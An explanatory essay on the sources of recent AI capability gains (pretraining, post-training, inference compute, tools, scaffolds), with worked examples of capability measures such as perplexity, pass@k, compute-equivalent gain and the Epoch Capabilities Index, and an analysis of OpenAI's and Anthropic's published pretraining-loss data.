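# Where near-term AI capability gains come from: tools, multimodality, synthetic data, post-training and core reasoning

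## What can make an AI system better, and what does "core reasoning" mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude combine such a model with software that lets it hold a conversation, search the web or run programs. These systems have improved quickly since 2023. Their developers have trained the underlying models on more and better text, trained them further on particular skills, let them use more computation when answering, and connected them to tools and to new kinds of input such as images.

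Researchers disagree about how much each source contributes to the improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of text. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed his data but objected that a measure of that one process is "missing at least half the picture". The dispute is partly about facts and partly about where one source of improvement stops and the next begins. A concrete problem helps to clarify the second question.

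### One question, from base model to tools

Here is a question in the style of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. For how many positive whole numbers n up to 17,290 is n² + n + 1 divisible by 1,729? A good student factors 1,729 into 7 × 13 × 19 and finds that exactly two remainders of n work for each prime. Each combination of these remainders gives exactly one remainder for 1,729, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 remainders work. The range contains ten full cycles of 1,729, so the answer is 10 × 8 = 80.

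To build an AI system that can reach that answer, developers start with pretraining, in which they train a network to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The collection includes number theory textbooks and old contest solutions, so the base model this produces probably carries the facts it needs. But a base model continues text, so it may follow a contest question with another question instead of an answer. *AutoTrainess* (2026) lists AIME 2025 scores for four small open models. The base versions averaged 1.67%, and the versions that their makers had trained as assistants averaged 29.17%. With 30 questions per model, the base versions got 2 of 120 answers right and the assistant versions got 35.

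Many developers now add mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as a stage that uses less data than pretraining but more than fine-tuning, and mixes specialized data with general text. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists training on large-scale synthetic data among the stage's uses. Synthetic data is training data that models have written, rewritten or selected, such as ten thousand solved exercises on remainders. A model still counts as a base model here after mid-training.

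Everything after that is post-training. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, train it on people's or models' preferences between answers, and apply reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when it earns a reward. When the example answers come from another model, usually a stronger one, the method is called distillation, which the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) treats as one of the field's main strands. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example answers. The model attempts the question many times, an automatic check called a verifier compares each final answer with 80, and training raises the probability of the token sequences that ended in a match. For programming tasks, the verifier is typically a suite of tests.

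Scores do not rise evenly across the training stages. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on an open model, gives AIME 2026 scores of 47 after mid-training, 53 after fine-tuning on examples and 70 after preference training. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, hardly moved with fine-tuning (50.4 to 50.7) and then rose to 57.3. So this model could solve close to half the contest problems before post-training began, while the four base models in *AutoTrainess* could solve almost none of theirs. Because the models and contests differ, the gap does not measure the effect of mid-training, but it is a reason not to assume that a base model cannot yet reason.

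The post-trained model now has to answer the question. Most current models write out intermediate steps, called reasoning tokens, before they answer. Inference compute is the computation they use for these steps and for repeated attempts. Without reasoning tokens, the model has to produce "80" straight away, but with a few thousand it can factor 1,729, try remainders, find a mistake and start over. Developers offer the amount of reasoning as a setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 at five levels of effort, from "none" to "xhigh", without changing the models.

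An AI model runs inside a scaffold, or harness, which controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where notes and files go and when the run ends, according to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026). Programmers summarize this as "agent = model + harness", a formula that *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces to a LangChain engineering series of early 2026. Scaffolds can matter a good deal. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a mobile-app programming test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the test had 50 tasks, so the model solved one task in the first harness and six in the second.

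For the contest question, the useful tool is a code interpreter. The model writes a four-line program that tries all 17,290 values of n, and the scaffold runs it and returns 80. This requires no number theory. The grader receives the same correct answer as before, so it cannot tell that the model used a loop instead of a mathematical argument.

Multimodality, the ability to handle images, sound or video as well as text, matters from the first step, when the model reads the question. A text-only model can't attempt a question that arrives as a photograph of an exam page. A multimodal model can, but misreading an exponent will lead to a wrong answer, just as a mistake in arithmetic would.

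### Three measures of core reasoning

People who ask whether "reasoning itself" has improved want to know what a system can do without tools or other aids. There are at least three ways to measure that.

One is the base model's loss, also called log-perplexity. This is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the next token in text it was not trained on.

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

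Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, given everything before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this calculation as looking up each probability, taking its negative natural logarithm, and averaging the results. Suppose the next three tokens are "is", "divisible" and "by", and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, and their average is about 0.77. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, where lower is better. Here it is about 2.15, so the model was roughly as unsure as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens.

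The case for using loss this way rests on an old idea, that a good predictor is a good compressor and that compression requires understanding. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plotted models' average benchmark scores against how well they compressed text and fitted a straight line. But loss measures only the base model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and noted that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Loss also varies with the text chosen and with how a model splits text into tokens. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the test text for OpenAI's published figures came from its own codebase.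 Loss can also fail entirely to reflect ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be very capable.

A more direct measure is accuracy on unfamiliar problems, without tools and within a fixed token budget. *PRIOR* (2026), for example, trains a small multimodal model that can enlarge parts of an image and run Python code. It then tests the model with up to eight tool calls and again with none, keeping the rest of the protocol the same, including the limit of 8,192 tokens. Without a fixed budget, a model could appear to reason better only because it writes ten times as much text.

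Outsiders applying this measure can rarely confirm that a problem is unfamiliar to a model, so evaluators prefer contests held after the training data ends. Testing without tools can also understate the reasoning ability of a model trained to rely on them. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) documents a case in which text-only reasoning got worse after fine-tuning only on examples that used tools. A low score without tools may therefore reflect a reliance on tools that other training could reverse.

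The remaining candidate is the range of problems that a model can solve if it gets many tries. Its usual form is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Evaluators normally estimate it from a larger sample. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all wrong. One correct answer in ten attempts gives a pass@5 of 0.5. Averaging over all the problems gives the score for the test. The measure is generous at large k, particularly when the set of possible answers is small. Someone who picks AIME answers at random has about a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in a thousand tries.

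These measures can rank the same models in different orders. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article that show this. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (about 0.876 versus 0.902), which means it gives the correct next token a probability about 2.6% higher on (geometric) average. But o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 scores 137 on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 respectively. AECI does not hold the token budget fixed, so some of o3's lead may come from longer thinking.

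Accuracy and pass@k can disagree just as sharply. One model might solve the same 40 problems out of 100 every time and never solve the rest, while another solves each of 80 problems one time in ten. On a single attempt they score 40% and 8%. With 50 attempts they score 40% and almost 80%. Which is the better reasoner depends on whether a verifier is available to pick out the good attempts, and on whether further training can make the second model reliable. The question about further training is part of a long dispute over what RLVR teaches. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) measured both accuracy and pass@k before reinforcement learning began, and found that the conventionally staged model that was strongest then was not the strongest at the end.

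From here on, "core reasoning" means accuracy on unfamiliar problems without tools and within a fixed token budget, unless stated otherwise. It is the only one of these measures that covers the model people use while excluding the code interpreter and extra hours of computation.

### Why the sources overlap

Gains from different sources of improvement can't be neatly separated and added up. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) reports results for a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) at each stage of training. Prompted to use tools, the starting model averaged 62.9% on the paper's benchmarks. Fine-tuning on solutions from a larger teacher model, with the reasoning carried out in code, lowered its average to 48.1%. Reinforcement learning then raised it by 29.9 points to 78.0%, well above the teacher's 64.7%.

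The 15-point net gain belongs to the combination of synthetic data, distillation, RLVR and tool use in this experiment. Few people would attribute a 14.8-point loss to distillation and a gain twice that size to reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuning was meant to teach a format, and reinforcement learning then worked on a model that already reasoned in code. Longer thinking does not explain the gain for this model, whose answers stayed between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens throughout reinforcement learning. A smaller version with 1.7 billion parameters, however, roughly doubled its response length in the final stage.

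Training can also make a model think longer. When *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* applied reinforcement learning to another 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy, response length and the number of tool calls all increased. An analyst could reasonably classify that result under post-training, inference compute or tools. The training stages themselves are becoming less distinct. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) moves reinforcement learning into the middle stage, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* mixes mid-training data into the last part of pretraining.

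Scaffolds also blur the line. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model uses 5% of a benchmark's examples to write a scaffold for a weaker model, which is then tested on the other 95%. The weaker model's parameters never change, so any increase in its score is a scaffold gain by definition, but the ideas in the scaffold came from the stronger model's reasoning. Distillation would have put similar ideas into the weaker model's parameters.

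"Tools versus reasoning" is therefore a question of how much each contributes to the same result. In the contest question they depend on each other, because the brute-force loop works only if the model can turn the question into a correct program. If 17,290 were replaced with a thirty-digit number, the loop would never finish, so the system would have to find the repeating cycle first and use code only for checking. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on software-repair tasks that vary either the model or the harness. In one harness, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. With GPT-4o, reported scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness. Neither effect is negligible, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups' reports.

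Tools can even make a model less accurate. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models lost an average of 24 points of accuracy on simple AIME problems once they had tools. It is less clear how much of that drop the tools caused. The number of "simple" problems differs between models, which suggests that the label depends on what each model could already solve. Scores on problems chosen that way tend to drop on a second test, even without tools.

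Knowing what caused past gains matters most for forecasting. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company may have gotten a single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which case the new pace may simply continue. Alternatively, Anthropic's later jump may have come from AI coding agents starting to speed up AI development. That gain would compound, since better agents would help build better agents, and a straight line through past scores would underestimate future ones. The data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist says, and both explanations fit them for now.

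Which part of an AI system improves also affects who else can use the gain. Better parameters stay with the company that trained them unless it releases them, whereas a scaffold is ordinary software that others can attach to a different model. A scaffold made for one model can help or hurt another. *Reinforcement Building* (2026), which automatically builds harnesses for software-security work, found that a harness made for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised the success rate of Gemma-4-31B by 24.5 percentage points but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2. Gemma gained more, 32.2 points, from a harness built for it.

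## How can gains of different kinds be compared?

Gains on different benchmarks can't be compared directly in percentage points, because ten points on an easy test can take less improvement than two points on a hard one. A harness that raises the success rate on security tasks by 24.5 points is not necessarily a bigger advance than a training recipe that raises an average benchmark score by 15 points. Researchers mainly compare such gains by converting each one into the amount of extra training that would have produced it, or by fitting results from many benchmarks to a single scale of capability.

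### Converting a gain into training compute

Gains of different kinds can be compared in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is a reasonable unit because adding more training compute improves performance on most tasks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines a technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

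The calculation starts with several models from one family that differ only in how much compute went into their training. An analyst plots their benchmark scores against that compute and fits a curve, g, through the points. The analyst then tests a model that has the improvement and reads off the curve how much compute an unimproved model would need for the same score. Dividing by the compute that the improved model actually used gives the gain:

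$$\text{CEG} = \frac{g^{-1}(P)}{F}$$

Here P is the improved model's score, F is its training compute, and g⁻¹(P) is the compute at which the curve reaches P.

One case in the paper concerns verifiers for math problems. Earlier verifiers were trained only on whether a solution's final answer was right. A newer one was trained on people's judgments of every step, which raised the score by about 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, two models whose training compute differed roughly 200-fold had scored 52% and 72%. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, a 20-point gain takes 200 times the compute, and an 8-point gain takes 200^(8/20), or about 8 times, which is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). This estimate is sensitive to the size of the improvement, since a gain of 10 points would have given a CEG of 14. It also depends on the assumed logarithmic relationship, which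 two models aren't enough to test.

Often there are too few models to fit a curve, so only a lower bound can be estimated. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the CEG on those tests is above 20. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

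Davidson and colleagues sorted such techniques into five categories. The table gives one example of each, with the estimated gain and the cost of producing an answer relative to the same model without the technique.

| Category | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, math and dates | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10× |
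| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80× |
| Solution choice | A verifier that picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on a math test | 200× |
| Data | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | Unchanged |

Most of the estimates were above 5 and many were above 20. The estimate for training GPT-3 to follow instructions was above 3,900, but it was based on how often human raters preferred the model's responses, which is what the training had optimized. The same training did not improve performance on many standard language benchmarks. A fitted line gave an estimate of 1.2 million on one math benchmark for a model that was fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text and submitted its most common answer out of many. The paper calls some of these fitted values implausibly high.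 It derives all its estimates from other groups' published results and expresses little confidence in any single one.

The CEG also leaves out the compute needed to use an improvement. Picking the best of 100 attempts may improve performance as much as using 26 times the training compute, but each answer then takes about 200 times as much compute. This gain wouldn't count as core reasoning under the earlier definition, which fixes the token budget.

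Chain of thought shows how much these estimates depend on the comparison models. The estimate of 9 came from Google's PaLM family, whose largest model had too little training for its size. Extra compute therefore improved results less than it should have, so matching chain of thought seemed to take more compute than it really did. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with another company's models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. Part of the drop is probably because most of these benchmarks were less mathematical.

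On the eighth benchmark, thinking step by step raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, yet the formula gave 0.05, which would normally mean that it had lowered the score. The calculation made no sense here because, without step-by-step thinking, the larger model had done worse than the smaller one, so the fitted curve sloped downward.

### Gains that change with scale

The 2023 paper gave each technique's CEG at one scale and warned that it might differ at others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the CEG as a function of compute. They trained small models of two designs: the transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower, more demanding one. At 2017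 compute levels the factor would be about 77, though this is an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

If a gain grows with scale, the apparent speed of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose that nobody invents anything for five years while training budgets keep growing. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would still increase every year, so algorithms would seem to improve steadily if the LSTM were the baseline, but not if the transformer were.

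The choice of baseline matters equally for effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the CEG of the methods used. For example, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using methods with a CEG of 6 has an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁵ operations. This figure combines the effects of larger training runs and better methods, but it is meaningful only relative to a particular set of older methods at a particular scale.

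A suitable baseline for measuring post-training gains has also become harder to find. In 2023 an analyst could add chain of thought or a browser to a model and compare its performance with and without the addition. Developers now train models to reason at length and to call tools, and some introduce worked reasoning as early as mid-training. Outsiders may have no access to an otherwise identical model without this training.

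### One scale for models and benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI takes the other route with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score based on all the benchmarks for which the group has results. The method resembles item response theory, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes as a set of techniques for estimating test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the results. These techniques make it possible to compare two students who took different exams, as long as enough other students took both.

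Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the equation behind the index:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The score of model m on benchmark b depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D. The function σ converts that gap into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard problems. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

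Only the scores are known at the start. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of them, for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, slightly under a fifth of all possible pairs. Their program adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put the benchmarks on one scale. In Epoch AI's data, for instance, the original GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of contest problems. The program uses results like these to estimate how much harder the second benchmark is, so it can place a model tested only on the first relative to a model tested only on the second. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, replaced the original fitting procedure with one that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

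The equation uses only the differences between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves its predictions unchanged. So does halving them all and doubling the slopes. Somebody therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave an older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with an ECI of 150 is not 15% more capable than one with 130, just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15% hotter than 20.

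Differences between models are more informative, but they too depend on the fit. In a version of its index that Epoch AI published in 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is about 8 points above GPT-4.5. The gap is about 10 points in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, when its capability values are converted to the same scale, and 12 on Anthropic's own index. Each fit uses a different set of models and benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that a model's value may shift slightly as new results come in, even if that model's own results haven't changed.

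A point on the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in any particular skill. In the 2025 version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking scores 140.6 and GPT-5 at its medium setting scores 150, so the two steps are about the same size. On OTIS Mock AIME, the three models scored 7%, 69% and 87%. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, they scored 1%, 7% and 25%. The first step therefore matched a gain of 62 percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME but only 6 on FrontierMath, while the second matched a gain of 18 on both. Epoch AI argues that equal steps on the index should in theory be equally impressive, but this assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve once shifted and stretched. A differently shaped curve could change the sizes of the gaps between models without changing their ranking.

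Some measures have an outside anchor. The research organization METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* explains that the ECI has no such anchor, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, but this is an observed correlation and could change.

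A single number also hides specialization. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny programming model, and Llama 2-13B have almost the same GSM8K score (35% and 34%), yet their ECI values are about 21 points apart. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The index can therefore miss an improvement in one kind of input or task.

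The index says how far a model has advanced, without saying why. To bring in the causes, Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + a_m$$

Here a stands for the quality of a model's training methods and k for how much capability rises with additional compute. If k is known, any gain in capability can be converted into a multiple of training compute. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each generation trained with a single recipe, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. A gain of 0.3 units on their scale is equivalent to using 4.5 times the compute if k is 0.20, and 12 times if it is 0.12. This uncertainty affects every claim that an advance was "equivalent to" some multiple of compute.

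### Why the order of counting matters

Even with a perfect unit of measurement, dividing a gain between two sources can require an arbitrary choice. The invented figures below show how a developer's old and new models score on one benchmark, with and without tools.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 50% | 80% |

When a model and its tools change together, the gain can be split between them in more than one arithmetically correct way, depending on which change is counted first. Suppose a developer replaces an old model without tools with a new model that has them, and the score rises from 40% to 80%. The new model without tools scores 50%, so counting the model first credits it with 10 points and the tools with 30. The old model with tools scores 55%, so counting the tools first credits them with 15 points and the model with 25.

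The discrepancy arises because the two sources interact. Tools add 15 points to the old model and 30 to the new one, and the extra 15 points can't be credited to either source alone because they appear only when both are present. A common compromise is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. It averages each source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. Here the model gets (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points and the tools get (30 + 15) / 2 = 22.5, so each is credited with half of the interaction.

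That is a fair convention, but it doesn't measure a property of the system. There may be no single correct share to credit to tools, but two narrower questions do have answers: how much the new model would lose without its tools (30 points), and how much the old model would have gained from having them (15 points). Answering both requires all four scores. If the developer publishes only the 40% and the 80%, any split is consistent with the data. With five sources of improvement, a full Shapley calculation needs results for 32 combinations.

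Some apparent interactions come from the percentage scale. Suppose that tools raise one model from 50% to 80% and a stronger model from 80% to 94%. The second gain is less than half as large in percentage points, but in both cases tools multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four. On the ECI's scale, which is built on odds of this kind, the two gains would be about equal. The interaction in the invented table remains after this conversion, because tools multiply the old model's odds by 1.8 and the new model's by 4.

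Improvements can strengthen or weaken each other's effects. Davidson and colleagues noted that chain of thought usually helps larger models more and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. They also suspected that several techniques aimed at the same task would together give much less than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues later measured such a shortfall for changes to network design and training. The product of the separate gains was a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave 7.9. They divided this total among the changes by reducing the logarithm of each gain by the same proportion. This convention is also reasonable, but it may give different shares from Shapley's.

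### Where the conversions break down

Benchmark scores are poor measures of capability near the top and bottom of their range. On the ECI's curve, going from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as much added capability as going from 50% to 51%. When a test is nearly solved, one mislabeled question can therefore badly distort an estimate, and a CEG from the same test would be calculated from an almost flat curve. Very hard tests have a similar problem. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

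The choice of tests also introduces bias. Researchers who present a new technique have reason to report the benchmarks where it does best, and Davidson and colleagues expected this to inflate the highest CEG estimates. Developers can tune models to well-known tests, which raises the scores used to calculate the ECI.

Calculating a CEG also requires knowing the training compute, which leading companies rarely disclose in full. The estimate for the LATS agent, for example, relies on outside guesses that GPT-4 used ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations and that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this limit includes post-training and that many of the models used considerably less. Analysts who assumed larger training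 runs would have credited scale with gains that came from better methods. An upper limit still leaves the CEG uncertain, since it changes by a factor of five depending on whether a model used 10²⁶ operations or a fifth of that.

For some gains, no amount of pretraining would produce the same improvement. A model without a clock or a search tool can't know today's date, and a model that can only write text can't run a chemistry experiment. The compute needed to equal the improved system is infinite, so the CEG is meaningless. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many of the scaffolds they reviewed. They thought comparing two agent designs was a more promising way to calculate a CEG, since both can at least attempt the tasks, but they found little data for such comparisons.

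## How much progress came from pretraining and how much from what follows it?

A researcher could cleanly separate the effects of the training stages by taking one base model, training it further in several ways and comparing the results. Outsiders can't do this with the leading companies' models, and they couldn't even tell which of those models had equally good bases until November 22, 2026, when Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan followed with Anthropic's curve on December 4. The two were discussing whether AI companies should use loss to set limits on how far they advance before safety work catches up. Their data also provide a natural experiment, because several models have almost the same loss but very different benchmark scores.

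### What the two companies measured

OpenAI tested 13 models on the same text from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.904, meaning it gave the correct next token an average probability of about 40% (geometric mean). This probability is high because code repeats names and follows strict syntax, and it would be much lower for a novel.

Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that Anthropic used different text and that METR warns against comparing the two curves directly. Loss depends on the text and the tokenizer, so a lower loss at one company doesn't prove that its base models are better. Equal falls in loss may not mean equal progress either, because highly predictable text leaves less room for improvement. Loss is therefore useful only for comparing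 models from the same company.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

The table below shows the most informative models. The OpenAI losses come from Kaplan's article, as reported by oaoage. The last column gives scores from Epoch AI's public index, with 90% intervals, as a check on Anthropic's version. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024.

| Model | Released | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
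|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Similar for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | | 133 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
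| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | 140 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

From GPT-4o to o3, scores rose by 22 points on Anthropic's index and 18 on Epoch AI's, while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Over roughly the same period, GPT-4.5, which had a better base model, reached a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index and 9 higher on Epoch AI's. The stages after pretraining therefore added about twice as many points as the better base model did.

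That ratio is rough and could be wrong in either direction. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o and presumably had newer post-training as well, so pretraining may account for less than the full 9 or 10 points. But two base models with equal loss on code may not be equally good. If OpenAI gave o3's base model extra mid-training on mathematics, the base could have improved without predicting OpenAI's code any better, and that gain would be wrongly attributed to post-training.

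Open models provide a check because their developers say which base model they used. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base as DeepSeek-V3 and released the two less than a month apart. R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch AI's index and V3 scores 133.1. Alibaba's two July 2025 versions of Qwen3-235B also share a base, and the one that reasons at length scores 144.8, while the other scores 139.0. These gaps of about 6 points are less than half the 14-point gap between GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI released those two models seven months apart, so their gap probably includes other improvements. The non-reasoning versions of the open models may also have learned from reasoning models' outputs, which would narrow their gaps.

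None of these pairs separates the effect of RLVR from that of longer thinking, because o1 and o3 gained both at once. Part of the 22 points therefore comes from inference compute, which doesn't count as core reasoning.

The comparison also lacks a model with GPT-4.5's base and o3's reasoning training, which would show whether a better base makes reinforcement learning more effective. GPT-4o has the weaker base without reasoning training, o3 has the weaker base with it, and GPT-4.5 has the stronger base without it. The nearest substitute for the missing model is GPT-5.5, which Mowshowitz says has a similar loss to GPT-4.5. It scores 158.7 on Epoch AI's index, 21 points above GPT-4.5 and 12 above o3. But it came out a year after o3, and OpenAI's post-training had advanced by then, so the 12 points can't all be due to the base.

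The contrast is even larger over a longer period. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126.2 to 153.3 over those years.

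Pretraining research continued. Better pretraining methods can produce a stronger base model, or an equally strong one that is smaller and cheaper to run. OpenAI seems to have done a good deal of the latter. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. A cheaper base model makes each reinforcement-learning attempt and each reasoning token cheaper, so some of the gains that appear after pretraining depended on pretraining improvements that reduced the cost of running the model. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would reveal savings of this kind.

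### The faster fall in 2026

The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The average probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore grew by about 2% a year before the break and at a rate of about 17% a year after it. Their fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that appears on OpenAI's chart.

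The exact ratio deserves little weight because the fit divides only about a dozen points between two lines, and METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times depending on how it fits the trend. The measurement may also exaggerate the change, for several reasons.

A change of tokenizer can distort comparisons of loss between models. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the switch from the tokenizer used in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the one introduced with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens a text is split into. Suppose a piece of code takes 1,000 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.90, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens for the same code, a model that predicts the code equally well will have a loss of 900/950, or about 0.947, which is 0.047 higher.

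On these invented numbers, the switch would hide about two years of progress at the earlier rate. Restoring that progress would raise the rate for the slow period and reduce the acceleration from about seven times to between four and five. The switch happened in 2024, so it couldn't produce a break in 2026. It also doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, because all three came after it. It is more likely to affect the claim that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, since GPT-4 came before the switch and GPT-5.2 came after.

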